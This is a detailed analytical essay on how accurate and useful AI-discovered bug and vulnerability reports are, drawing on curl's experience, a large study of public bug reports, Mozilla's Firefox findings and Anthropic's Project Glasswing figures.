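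SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that some security specialists attributed the small number of findings to the quality of curl's code, which people have audited and tested heavily for years. Others agreed with Stenberg, and Erik Cabetas of Include Security said that several organisations with access to Mythos had told him of similar results. A reader of Stenberg's post asked whether the model had been prompted only once, in which case further runs might have found more. Stenberg did not know how much computation the scan had used.

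That argument is mainly about how many of curl's flaws the model missed, but a well-tested code base can also lower precision. Suppose a program has 100 real vulnerabilities and 1,000 harmless oddities, and a scanner flags 90% of the vulnerabilities and 2% of the oddities. It reports 90 vulnerabilities and 20 false alarms, for a precision of 82%. If earlier tools had already removed 90 of the vulnerabilities, the same scanner would report nine of the remaining ten and the same 20 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 31%. Low precision on curl therefore doesn't imply equally low precision on software that nobody has scanned before.

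curl was not close to running out of flaws, however. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as Stenberg mentioned in a post about attempts to rewrite curl in another programming language. The October release alone fixed more than twenty. Some of these may have entered the code after May, but many were probably there when the Mythos scan took place. The scan's report stated that it had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities and gave curl's defences as the reason. A reader could easily have taken this as assurance that few remained, and the evidence of the following months counts against such a reading.

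Heavy testing of curl's code is also a poor excuse for the errors in May. It leaves fewer real flaws to report, but the three false positives were documented behaviour reported as confirmed vulnerabilities. The scanner's operator could have checked curl's documentation.

### Patches and length

Some of OSS Scanner's proposed patches were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix. Stenberg doesn't say how many patches were in each group. The backwards finding shows why a maintainer has to understand even a plausible patch before applying it. Stenberg found that the earlier AI tools could often produce a patch too, but it was usually not a complete fix.

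He was also annoyed by the length of the reports, which he found excessive however simple or complicated the issue was. He thinks human reporters still do this much better. AI-written reports to curl are now commonly hundreds of lines long and repetitive, and he would like the sender to begin with a short paragraph in their own words. OSS Scanner's reports have no human sender to write one, so the maintainers have to find the main point of each of the 45 reports themselves.

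The real problems also needed fixing, and eleven of the reported bugs were still open on 18 November. Projects that join OSS Scanner can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as malicious and how to rate severity, which might reduce the number of ordinary bugs labelled as vulnerabilities. Stenberg does not mention giving such instructions before the first scan. He wrote that curl had joined willingly because reports of flaws help improve it, but might reconsider if the findings remained so trivial.

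## A study of 120,918 public bug reports

Most of curl's reports claim vulnerabilities in a single, heavily tested project. Liu and colleagues looked much more widely, at ordinary public bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. They examined how complete the reports were, whether maintainers accepted them, and which uses of AI correlated with acceptance.

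### How the study worked

Liu and colleagues took the 100 most popular GitHub repositories for each of eight programming languages and kept the active software projects whose trackers received 500 to 4,000 entries over the period. They drew 100 of the 376 eligible projects at random and added the Linux kernel. A language model, GLM 5.3, separated bug reports from feature requests and support questions, which left 120,918 bug reports. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 and agreed with every label.

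The model then read each report and the discussion below it. It recorded how the sender had used AI, how complete the report was, and whether maintainers had judged the bug valid, invalid or neither by 24 October 2026. A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, repeated the work from the same instructions, and the reviewers settled disagreements by reading the original discussions. This procedure would not catch an error that both models made, such as misreading a maintainer's ambiguous reply in the same way.

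AI had some part in 3,000 of the reports, or 2.5%. Of these, 2,508 were AI-assisted, meaning that a person found the bug first and used AI to diagnose, reproduce or describe it. Another 396 were AI-discovered, meaning that an AI system found the bug first. In the remaining 96, maintainers suspected AI involvement but nobody confirmed it. The bugs in the two main groups are rather different. About 70% of AI-assisted reports came from failures in normal use of the software, while just over half of AI-discovered reports came from reading source code. AI-discovered reports are also very recent, with 23 in 2025 and 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

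A direct comparison of these 3,000 reports with the other 117,918 would be misleading, because AI use was concentrated in certain projects and periods. Python projects accounted for 47.5% of the AI-involved reports but only 23.8% of all reports. Suppose one project accepts 80% of its reports and another accepts 40%, regardless of who or what wrote them. If AI users mostly submit to the first project, their reports will look better than average even though AI made no difference.

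Liu and colleagues therefore compared AI-involved reports with other reports that the same project received in the same quarter. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to the quarters and projects with more AI-involved reports. The "adjusted" differences below come from this method.

### More complete, but not more often valid

The completeness rating depends on seven elements, including the affected component, the conditions that trigger the failure, the steps to reproduce it and the expected behaviour. A report rates high if all seven are concrete enough for a maintainer to investigate without major assumptions. Of the AI-involved reports, 50.7% rated high, against 33.8% of the others. Adjustment reduces this gap from 16.9 to 8.7 percentage points. AI-involved reports were less likely to omit any of the seven elements, but a quarter still lacked adequate steps to reproduce the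 bug.

Some of the remaining difference could come from the raters. Both were language models, and they may overrate text laid out the way they would lay it out. The human reviewers looked only at cases where the two models disagreed.

Adjustment changed the results for validity more. Among reports with a verdict, maintainers accepted 61.0% of those with AI involvement and 51.3% of the others. Within the same project and quarter, the acceptance rate was 0.37 points lower for reports with AI involvement, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. As a share of all reports, including those without a verdict, the adjusted difference was −1.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.8 to +1.2. The study therefore rules out a large overall difference in how often maintainers confirmed the two groups, at least as Liu and colleagues were able to separate them.

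### Hidden AI use and private reports

That separation depends on the discussion containing evidence of AI use. If a sender used AI without mentioning it and no maintainer suspected it, the report went into the comparison group.

This probably happened often. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, in which about one in five contributors said they never mention AI use. The survey asked about code contributions, and people may be more or less open about bug reports. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports that 35% of projects have a policy that permits AI-assisted contributions, 10% ban them, and 32% have no policy and plan none. Senders have an obvious reason not to disclose AI use to a project that bans it.

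Liu and colleagues found AI involvement in 8.3% of reports from the third quarter of 2026. Stenberg, writing about the same months, thought AI had played some part in every report curl received. People who look for vulnerabilities may well use AI more than people whose program has just crashed, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Hidden AI use makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose maintainers accept 60% of reports from people working alone and 50% of reports with AI involvement, and a quarter of the comparison group secretly used AI. The comparison group's rate will then be 57.5%, and the measured gap will be 7.5 points instead of 10. People who disclose their AI use may also be more careful than people who hide it, which would raise the AI-involved group's acceptance rate. The finding of no difference therefore applies to reports with visible AI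 use, and is weaker evidence about AI use in general.

The 96 suspected reports have the opposite problem. Maintainers accepted only 38.6% of those they decided, but they are more likely to suspect AI when a report is already going wrong, so the low rate may reflect that selection more than any effect of AI.

The study includes no private reports, so it omits much of the material that provoked the complaints about AI slop, as well as the results of more careful private work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports to six projects. That is a quarter as many as all the AI-discovered reports in the study. It is hard to guess whether including private reports would raise or lower the rates.

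### Reports without a verdict

Maintainers gave no clear verdict on almost half of all AI-involved reports and well over half of those where AI discovered the bug. Liu and colleagues give the following unadjusted rates.

| How AI was involved | Reports | Valid | Invalid | Undecided | Valid among decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered | 396 | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| AI-assisted | 2,508 | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
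| Suspected | 96 | 22.9% | 36.5% | 40.6% | 38.6% |
| None known | 117,918 | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

Of the 396 AI-discovered reports, 101 were valid, 48 were invalid and 247 were undecided. Maintainers confirmed a bug in 25.5% of all the reports (101 out of 396) and in 67.8% of the reports on which they reached a verdict (101 out of 149).

The share of AI-discovered reports that describe real bugs is between 25.5%, if every undecided report is wrong, and 87.9% (348 out of 396), if every one is right. The study does not narrow this range. Maintainers rejected only 12.1% of the reports mainly because they judged few of them, so this figure does not show that AI-discovered reports are seldom wrong. Of the 149 reports they did judge, they rejected about a third.

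After adjustment, the share that maintainers confirmed was 10.9 points lower for AI-discovered reports than for others from the same project and quarter, the only clear disadvantage in the verdicts. Among reports that received a verdict, it was 3.7 points lower, with a confidence interval from −13.3 to +6.3, so the study can't show whether AI-discovered reports fare better or worse once judged. The lower confirmed share seems to come at least partly from maintainers not reaching a verdict.

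The table contains a hint that AI may be worse than people at finding bugs by reading code. Across the whole dataset, maintainers accepted 79.1% of decided reports that came from source code review, the highest rate of any discovery method. Nearly all of those reports had no known AI involvement. AI-discovered reports also came mostly from source code review, but maintainers accepted only 67.8% of the decided ones. This comparison is crude because it mixes projects and periods, and because a sizable share of the AI-discovered reports came from other methods.

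### Who looks at AI-discovered reports

Maintainers replied to fewer than 20% of AI-discovered reports within 30 days. Liu and colleagues also counted the actions maintainers took in their replies, such as asking for information, examining the code, trying to reproduce the failure or proposing a fix. In the first 30 days, AI-discovered reports received an average of 0.93 such actions, compared with 2.00 for reports without known AI involvement. The adjusted difference was also 0.93 actions.

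Maintainers did more work on AI-assisted reports than on others, by 0.46 actions per report after adjustment. They investigated the code and tried to reproduce the failure more often. They also asked for more information, even though these reports were more complete. Liu and colleagues think maintainers needed to find out which statements described something the sender had seen and which were guesses by the AI.

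The researchers attribute the neglect of AI-discovered reports to their origin. A report that starts from reading code may describe a failure nobody has encountered, and there may be nobody behind it who can answer questions or say why it matters. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Maintainers might equally have ignored these reports because of their length (the median was about 2,850 characters) or because they recognised them as AI-written.

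Of the 160 AI-discovered reports that closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict on whether they were right, and 71 of those had no comments. A closed report in a public tracker is therefore poor evidence that it was wrong or that someone fixed the bug.

Maintainers can give a clear verdict without rerunning the failure, and many verdicts appear to rest on reading the report and the code. In the first 30 days, maintainers made an average of 0.10 attempts at reproduction or testing per AI-discovered report, counting requests that the sender run a further test. This means at most about one in ten of these reports received any such attempt. For reports without known AI involvement, the average was 0.30, so at most about three in ten did. Some maintainers will have tested later, or tested without mentioning it. Reading can be enough to confirm a reversed check like the one in OpenSSL, but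 it is less reliable for a failure that depends on timing or unusual input.

Maintainers now also use AI when responding to bug reports. The share of their replies that came from an AI bot, or from a maintainer who acknowledged using AI, rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.4% in the first nine months of 2026, and reached 6.9% in August. These replies most often examined code or proposed fixes. The share is still too small to have affected the overall rates much, but verdicts in later data may less often be independent human checks.

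### Which uses of AI go with valid reports

To find out what distinguishes valid reports from invalid ones, Liu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 68,773 reports with a verdict. It estimates, as odds ratios, how validity varies with each use of AI, holding constant the other uses, the project, the quarter, the method of discovery and the completeness of the report.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A report with an 80% chance of being valid has odds of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. An odds ratio of 2.25 multiplies those odds to 9, or a chance of 90%. A report that starts at 50% has odds of 1, which become 2.25, or a chance of 69%. The increase in the chance therefore depends on the starting point, and an odds ratio of 2.25 doesn't make a report 2.25 times as likely to be valid. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

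| What the sender used AI for | Valid among decided | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction and testing | 81.2% | 2.25 | 1.16–4.38 |
| Diagnosis | 65.9% | 1.42 | 1.07–1.87 |
| Proposing a fix | 64.6% | 1.36 | 1.02–1.82 |
| Writing the report | 63.9% | 1.05 | 0.78–1.41 |
| Searching for information | 56.8% | 0.93 | 0.72–1.20 |
| Debugging support | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.39–1.12 |

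Only reproduction and diagnosis remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The estimate for writing is close to 1, which fits the earlier argument that polish no longer helps a maintainer sort reports.

The order of the table is less certain than it looks. Diagnosis passed the threshold and proposing a fix just missed it, but their odds ratios are almost the same. The result for reproduction is stronger but imprecise. For a report that starts at 50%, the interval runs from 54% to 81%. Liu and colleagues could identify the AI's tasks in 2,084 AI-assisted reports. Only 12.7% of them, or about 265, involved reproduction or testing, while more than half involved diagnosis.

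The results also don't establish that having an AI write a reproducer makes a report more likely to be right. When a bug is easy to trigger, the sender is more likely to produce a working test and the maintainer is more likely to confirm the failure, whether or not the test helped. Senders who test may also be more careful in other ways, and the statistical model doesn't include a measure of their skill. And a sender whose AI tries to reproduce a bug and fails may never send the report. In that case, testing would improve what reaches the maintainer by removing false reports, not by making the remaining ones more convincing. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly choosing which suspected bugs an AI tries to reproduce before anyone reports them.

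### AI-generated reproducers and claims

Another result complicates the one for reproduction. Liu and colleagues identified 34 reproducers in the reports that were explicitly AI-generated. Maintainers used 13 of them, asked for more in 13 cases and rejected eight (23.5%), compared with 5.1% of other reproducers. With so few cases, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 40%, but even 12% is more than twice the rate for other reproducers.

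The two findings are compatible, because a real bug can be reported with a faulty reproducer. There are also far fewer reproducers labelled as AI-generated than reports in which AI helped with reproduction, so most of the tests that AI helped to build probably had no such label. The label may have made maintainers more critical, or it may have come up mainly when something went wrong.

Maintainers rejected 59.5% of 148 explicitly AI-generated claims about causes, behaviour or security impact, and 54.7% of other such claims. The difference is statistically significant when Liu and colleagues compare claims from the same quarter, but it is small compared with either rate. These percentages may exaggerate how often the claims were wrong, since a maintainer who agrees with an explanation may fix the bug without commenting on it. Maintainers also rejected 54.2% of the fixes proposed in explicitly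 AI-generated text and 49.8% of other proposed fixes, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even in valid reports, maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of technical claims and about a third of proposed fixes. The figure for fixes, 33.76%, must include some that people wrote or that nobody had labelled, because only 83 fixes were explicitly AI-generated and no whole number of rejections out of 83 or fewer gives that percentage. Misdiagnosing a real bug is therefore probably a common failing of bug reports in general, which AI has inherited.

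### Why maintainers rejected reports

The facts in a rejected AI-involved report were not always wrong. In 25.4% of rejections, maintainers replied that the software was behaving as intended, and in 22.5% that the problem was outside the project's scope, for instance because it affected an unsupported version. A rejection could have more than one reason. These are mistakes about what the software is meant to do or what the project covers, like many of those in the scans of curl.

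Incorrect technical claims and failures that nobody could reproduce were more common among rejected AI-involved reports than among other rejected reports, by 4.6 and 3.7 percentage points. For AI-discovered reports, the difference in incorrect claims was 14.4 points. This is consistent with their coming from code reading, where it is easy to describe a path through the program that no input can take. But the group contains only 48 rejected reports, so the difference amounts to about seven reports. AI-assisted reports had more trouble with reproduction. Their senders had usually seen a real failure but couldn't always tell maintainers how to reproduce it.

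### Improvement over time

Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the share judged valid rose by 4.9 percentage points a quarter (confidence interval 3.7 to 6.1), after adjusting for differences between projects and between kinds of AI involvement. The trend remains when Liu and colleagues leave out the most recent quarter. At that pace, the share would rise by almost 50 points over the ten quarters from the start of 2024 to the summer of 2026.

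The share of reports without a verdict also rose, from 43.2% in 2024 to 52.2% in 2026, which could make the reports look better than they are. If maintainers increasingly leave bad reports unanswered, good reports will make up a larger share of those with a verdict, even if nothing else changes. A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the rise in the valid share. If 57 of every 100 reports in 2024 had a verdict and half of those were valid, removing the verdicts from nine bad reports would raise the valid share from 50% to 59%. The estimated trend implies a rise of around 39 points between the middle of 2024 and the middle of 2026.

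Liu and colleagues credit the improvement to newer models that can use tools and discard obvious mistakes before anyone submits a report. That would fit what Stenberg and Kroah-Hartman saw in their own projects in 2026. However, the trend covers only AI-involved reports. If reports without AI also improved, perhaps because the projects changed how they handle reports, better models would explain less of the improvement. This is a real possibility, because the ten-point lead disappeared after adjustment, which means that other reports from the same projects and quarters did about as well.

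### The 53 reports that the researchers sent

Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports, all about bugs that AI had found by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each report named the tested version and the affected component, and included a minimal reproducer, the commands to build and run it, and the resulting stack trace. Before submitting, they reran every reproducer on the latest version and had colleagues check that the test program used the library correctly. They disclosed the use of AI, and a named person answered questions.

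Maintainers accepted 37 of the 53 reports (69.8%), rejected two and had not decided on the other 14. They accepted 94.9% of the reports they had decided on. The two they rejected were the report whose failures appeared only with sanitisers and one that described a weakness they did not think worth fixing.

The researchers compare the 69.8% valid share with 25.5% for AI-discovered reports in their dataset. Much of this gap arises because maintainers reached a verdict on 74% of the 53 reports but only 38% of the AI-discovered ones. If they had decided 74% of the AI-discovered reports too, and accepted the same proportion of decided reports as before, the valid share would have doubled to about 50%. Prompt replies from a responsible person may have led to some of the verdicts on the 53 reports, which would be a real benefit of the method.

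But nobody sent a matching set of reports without the extra checks, so this was not a controlled test. The researchers chose the bugs and the projects, and they knew they would publish the results. All 53 bugs came from fuzzing, which starts from an actual crash, whereas only 4.3% of the AI-discovered reports in the dataset (about 17) did. The result shows that a careful team can achieve a high acceptance rate with AI-discovered bugs. It is still unknown how much each precaution contributed, or whether the precautions would help as much with bugs found by reading code.

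Fuzzing doesn't guarantee good reports either. Fuzzing a library requires a harness, a small program that calls the library's functions, and a harness that calls them incorrectly can crash a sound library. *FuzzAgent* (2026), a paper by some of the same researchers, gives an idea of how much filtering this can require. It describes an AI system that fuzzed 20 libraries and collected 1,098 crash reports. The system removed duplicates and harness errors, which left 128 candidate bugs. The researchers discarded 20 of these when they tried to reproduce them, and six more after hearing from maintainers. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the remaining 102. Liu and colleagues do not say that their 53 reports came from this system.

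In five of the six cases that maintainers disputed, the program did fail as described. Three of these concerned behaviour that the project expected but had not documented. For example, the maintainers of the video library libvpx closed a report that it ran out of memory, on the grounds that the format allows images of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels. In the other two, the maintainers considered the problem outside the scope of the current release. The sixth case was a harness error that the researchers had missed.

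For comparison, the researchers ran three earlier AI-based fuzzing tools and checked the results by hand. The tools reported a total of 844 candidate bugs, of which ten were real.

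## Findings by Anthropic's models in Firefox and other projects

Anthropic has reported far more AI-discovered bugs than the 53 that Liu and colleagues submitted. In February 2026 it sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and by November it had sent more than 5,000 across open-source projects. Outside security specialists checked some of these findings first, but others were sent without this review, often because the maintainers had asked to receive every finding.

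### 112 reports to Mozilla

According to Anthropic, its researchers first had Claude Opus 4.6 look for bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. After twenty minutes, Claude reported that the engine used a block of memory after freeing it. One researcher confirmed the bug in the latest Firefox on a separate virtual machine, and then two colleagues did too. They sent Mozilla a description of the bug and a patch that Claude had written and they had checked. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program.

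The researchers checked a few more findings by hand and shared them. Mozilla then encouraged them to send the rest in bulk without validating each one, even when they weren't sure a crash mattered for security. So most of the 112 reports probably reached Mozilla without a human check, but with a test case that had already crashed the program.

According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, the work uncovered 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity, and 90 other bugs. These add up to 112, which matches Anthropic's total of "unique" reports, so Mozilla seems to have accepted every report as a real bug. Neither organisation says this outright, and Anthropic's total may leave out duplicates. Some of the less serious findings were assertion failures, in which a program stops itself because a condition its programmers relied on does not hold. Fuzzing often finds these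 too, but Claude also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

Of the 112 reports, 22 (20%) were vulnerabilities. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 15% to 16% of reports that curl confirmed in April, because people who write to curl's security team are claiming a vulnerability, whereas Anthropic was sending crashes that Mozilla had asked to see. The other 90 reports therefore can't all be counted as false claims of a vulnerability. Nobody has published how many of the 112 Anthropic believed to be vulnerabilities, so the precision of its security claims in this case is unknown.

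Even accurate reports were a burden. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, called them "a large influx" in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) and said that Mozilla had mobilised much as it would for a security incident. It pulled in several engineering teams to confirm the bugs and write patches, which few open-source projects could do.

### What a minimal test case made possible

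A minimal test case is an input cut down to little more than what triggers the failure. One that Mozilla later published is a web page containing a table, with one cell set to span all the remaining rows. The page then adds more than 65,535 rows, the largest number that fits in the 16 bits Firefox had set aside. Firefox limits such numbers elsewhere, but this combination bypassed the limit. Someone with only a written description would have to trace the code to find out whether the limit applied.

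Mozilla's engineers said that the test cases let them verify and reproduce each issue quickly, and they began adding fixes to Firefox within hours. For a suspected memory error, the work goes roughly like this:

1. An engineer opens the test case in a copy of Firefox built with AddressSanitizer.
2. If the sanitiser stops the browser, the failure is real.
3. The type of memory error it reports largely determines the severity rating.
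4. The stack trace shows where the program failed, and a short input leaves few features that could have caused it.
5. After writing a patch, the engineer runs the same test case to see whether the failure has gone.

A test case for a browser can also show whether the failure occurs in supported use. A browser is supposed to handle any web page, including one written by an attacker, so a page that corrupts Firefox's memory under normal settings shows how an attacker could reach the bug. By contrast, many of the reproducers sent to curl were programs that called its library in ways no real program would.

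This allows Mozilla to rate severity without asking reporters to demonstrate an attack. Its engineers rate a bug as high if ordinary behaviour such as visiting a page can trigger it and the sanitiser reports a symptom such as use of freed memory, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. They assume that a determined attacker could exploit any such bug. Reporters therefore have to prove less to get a high rating from Mozilla than from curl.

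To test how far these bugs were from working attacks, Anthropic had Claude try several hundred times to exploit the vulnerabilities it had found. The attempts cost about $4,000, and Claude succeeded in two cases. Both attacks worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal defences. Mozilla can rate a bug high without a demonstrated attack, because the rating is a judgement about what could happen. Its ratings may still be right, since a more capable attacker might succeed where Claude failed.

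Mozilla has not said what it would have done with the same reports if they had come without test cases, but it probably would not have invited them in bulk. Its engineers had earlier tried using models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for vulnerabilities by reading high-risk code, and gave up on scaling this because too many of the findings were false. They also say that plausible but wrong reports are easy to produce but take a lot of time and effort to answer.

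Still, the test cases may not be the only reason Mozilla trusted the reports. According to Anthropic, Mozilla's team said that minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches all helped. The reports also came from a known team that had already sent several good ones.

### Fewer than fifteen false positives

After fixing the first bugs, Mozilla built its own system for finding more. The system tells a model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The model can run its test cases and discard suspected bugs that it fails to reproduce. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the model from the first scan of curl, Mozilla found 271 security bugs that it fixed in Firefox 150. It rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A moderate rating means that an attack would require the victim to do something unusual and complicated,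 and a low rating covers annoyances such as a safe crash.

Mozilla accepted and fixed all 271 bugs, so that count does not show how often the system was wrong. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Grinstead said that Mozilla had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total. Even if all of them came from the search that found the 271 bugs, at least 95% of that search's findings (271 of 285) were real.

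That rate is excellent, but it covers only findings that survived the system's own tests. Mozilla has not published how many candidates the system discarded. Mozilla also ran the search and judged the results itself, although it had little reason to fix 271 bugs unless they were real. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

In most of the false positives, the model had caused the failure by changing some condition, for example by switching on a setting meant for testing. The failure was real, but ordinary users weren't exposed to it. Mozilla does allow some such changes, however. Firefox displays web pages in a sandbox, an isolated process with few privileges, and a model looking for a way out of the sandbox may rewrite the code that runs inside it, on the assumption that an attacker has already taken over that process through another bug. Engineers therefore can't dismiss a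 reproducer just because it modifies Firefox, and have to know which modifications an attacker could make.

Automatic checking works best where success is easy to define. For memory errors, Grinstead said, either the sanitiser triggers or the agent has to keep working. Other flaws need a different test. In wolfSSL, a cryptographic library, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. The library can accept a forged certificate without making a memory error, so a sanitiser might not detect the flaw. Demonstrating it convincingly requires a forged certificate that the library accepts.

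### How 1,587 findings came to be called valid

The wolfSSL flaw was discovered through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. About 50 partner organisations used Mythos Preview on their own systems, and Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Only the open-source work has public counts at each stage.

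Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the scans had produced 23,019 candidates by 22 May. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that no one has checked yet. The model rated 6,202 of the candidates as high or critical severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid. They agreed that 1,094 were of high or critical severity, which is 62.4% of those assessed and 69% of the valid ones.

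The reviewers came from six security research firms that Anthropic had engaged, and Anthropic's staff assessed a small number of findings. A reviewer reproduced the problem, decided whether it was a real bug and rated its severity. Once a finding was confirmed, the reviewer or Anthropic checked for an existing fix and wrote a report for the maintainers.

The table compares these figures with those on Anthropic's public dashboard in November. The May figure of 467 reports sent after review comes from *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, one of several outside audits by Patrick Garrity at the security company VulnCheck. The May figures for assessed and valid findings cover only those that the model rated high or critical, while the November figures cover all severities.

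| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by reviewers | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |

In May, 71% of the reports that had reached maintainers had skipped the review on which the 90.6% figure is based. In November, the share was 63%. A maintainer who receives a report from Anthropic therefore can't assume that it has a 90% chance of being valid without knowing whether it went through that review.

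### What the 90.6% is a share of

The 1,752 assessed findings were 28% of the 6,202 that the model rated high or critical, and 8% of all candidates. Anthropic says it gives priority to serious findings but does not say how it chose these 1,752. With so many findings, chance alone would shift the rate by only a percentage point or two, but the selection method could shift it much more. If the firms began with the findings that had the clearest reproducers, the remaining ones are probably less reliable.

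Anthropic expected the 6,202 findings to yield nearly 3,900 confirmed vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. This forecast assumes that reviewers will confirm the remaining 4,450 findings at the same 62.4% rate. If they confirmed them at half that rate, the total would be about 2,500.

The November rate, which covers all severities, is higher. This is some evidence that less serious candidates are not much worse, but they may still be scarce among the assessed findings. In the dashboard's comparison of severity ratings, Claude rated only 23% of the findings medium or low, compared with 73% of all candidates in May.

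"Valid" here, as in the earlier comparison with curl, means only that the bug is real, even if the project's maintainers would decline to fix it. The count also includes bugs that someone had already reported. Anthropic says it has to rely on the firms because it learns a maintainer's view only after sending the report. It accepts that the firms may sometimes be wrong, and calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slower, measure of impact.

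Outsiders can't recalculate the rate either. Anthropic keeps a public ledger that lists a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code calculated from the full text, and anyone can later use it to check that Anthropic hasn't altered the report. But the ledger isn't meant to include findings that the firms rejected, such as the 165 from May, so outsiders can't examine how the firms decided which findings were valid.

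The firms have some reason to be strict, since maintainers will see the reports they write. They may also have reason to be lenient, since they are Anthropic's contractors and Anthropic publishes the result. I would not give either incentive much weight without a sample of the rejected findings.

### Claude's severity ratings

Reviewers and maintainers disagreed with Claude about severity more often than about whether a bug was real. In May the reviewers rejected 165 of the 1,752 findings and lowered the severity of another 493 to below high. Agreement looked much better in November, when Anthropic's dashboard showed that Claude's ratings exactly matched the firms' for 88.0% of 1,868 findings. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms kept 1,373 (96%) in those two categories.

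The later comparison doesn't show that Claude had become that much better at rating severity. It leaves out findings that the firms judged invalid and covers only those on the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or intends to report. Anthropic reports the serious ones first, so a finding that a firm has downgraded is probably less likely to be on the ledger. The May figure of 69% of valid findings is older but is the fairer estimate.

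Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that maintainers rated findings as less severe than Claude did. Among findings on the ledger rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings (51.3 out of 91.5). Garrity does not give the number of findings, and they may not be typical, because a maintainer's rating normally appears only after the project has published an advisory.

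Anthropic attributes the disagreement to Claude assessing severity without each project's own rules. Its disclosure policy is generally to accept the maintainer's rating. Garrity suspects that the model makes a generic judgement without expert instructions. He also complains that the ledger lacks the inputs to CVSS, a standard scoring system, such as whether an attacker needs a password. Without them, outsiders can't tell which assumption led to the disagreement.

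### Favourable replies and outside audits

The partners' comments are mostly favourable. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and that Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. XBOW, which makes automated security tests, praised the model's "absolutely unprecedented precision". Anthropic, which makes the model, published both comments, and neither includes a count of false positives. Mozilla's figures are better evidence because Mozilla published them itself, along with a sample of the bug reports.

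Open-source maintainers gave a more mixed response. Several told Anthropic that they had very little time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so that they could design patches. High-severity and critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such bugs that Anthropic had reported. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Schneier found it odd that so few had patches. He thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it withheld. Anthropic withholds details of unpatched flaws because attackers could use them, and it has since published the details of some findings.

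The number of patches grew to 629 by November, or 12% of the 5,087 reports. A patch is good evidence that the maintainers accepted a report, but they may also have accepted reports they haven't patched. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, and the dashboard doesn't show how many of those they agreed with. The share of reports that maintainers consider valid is therefore unknown, beyond the 12% or so that they have fixed.

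Garrity's audits give a much lower count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings marked as fixed on the ledger, 15 more than in September. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity had already pointed out in September that the ledger and the dashboard did not match. The German site KIberblick compared his November figures with the dashboard, and its *Glasswing* (2026) concluded that part of his criticism was sound and part rested on a reading that Anthropic's numbers don't support.

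VulnCheck also counted 442 CVE identifiers that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. This is a poor measure of how many bugs the models found, because one identifier can cover many bugs. Mozilla grouped 316 bugs it had found internally for Firefox 150 under three identifiers. KIberblick notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners find and quietly fix in their own software.

Garrity asked how the 94.2% rate accounts for the 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings that the ledger contained by November. In the worst case, all of them were among the 6,009 findings that the firms judged valid. Removing the duplicates and counting every withdrawn finding as wrong would then leave 3,936 valid findings out of 4,722, or 83%. But some withdrawals only mean that Anthropic edited an entry and gave it a new hash, and many of the duplicates probably never went through the firms. So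 the duplicates and withdrawals could lower the rate noticeably, but they don't show that most of the findings were false.

### What checking before sending changed

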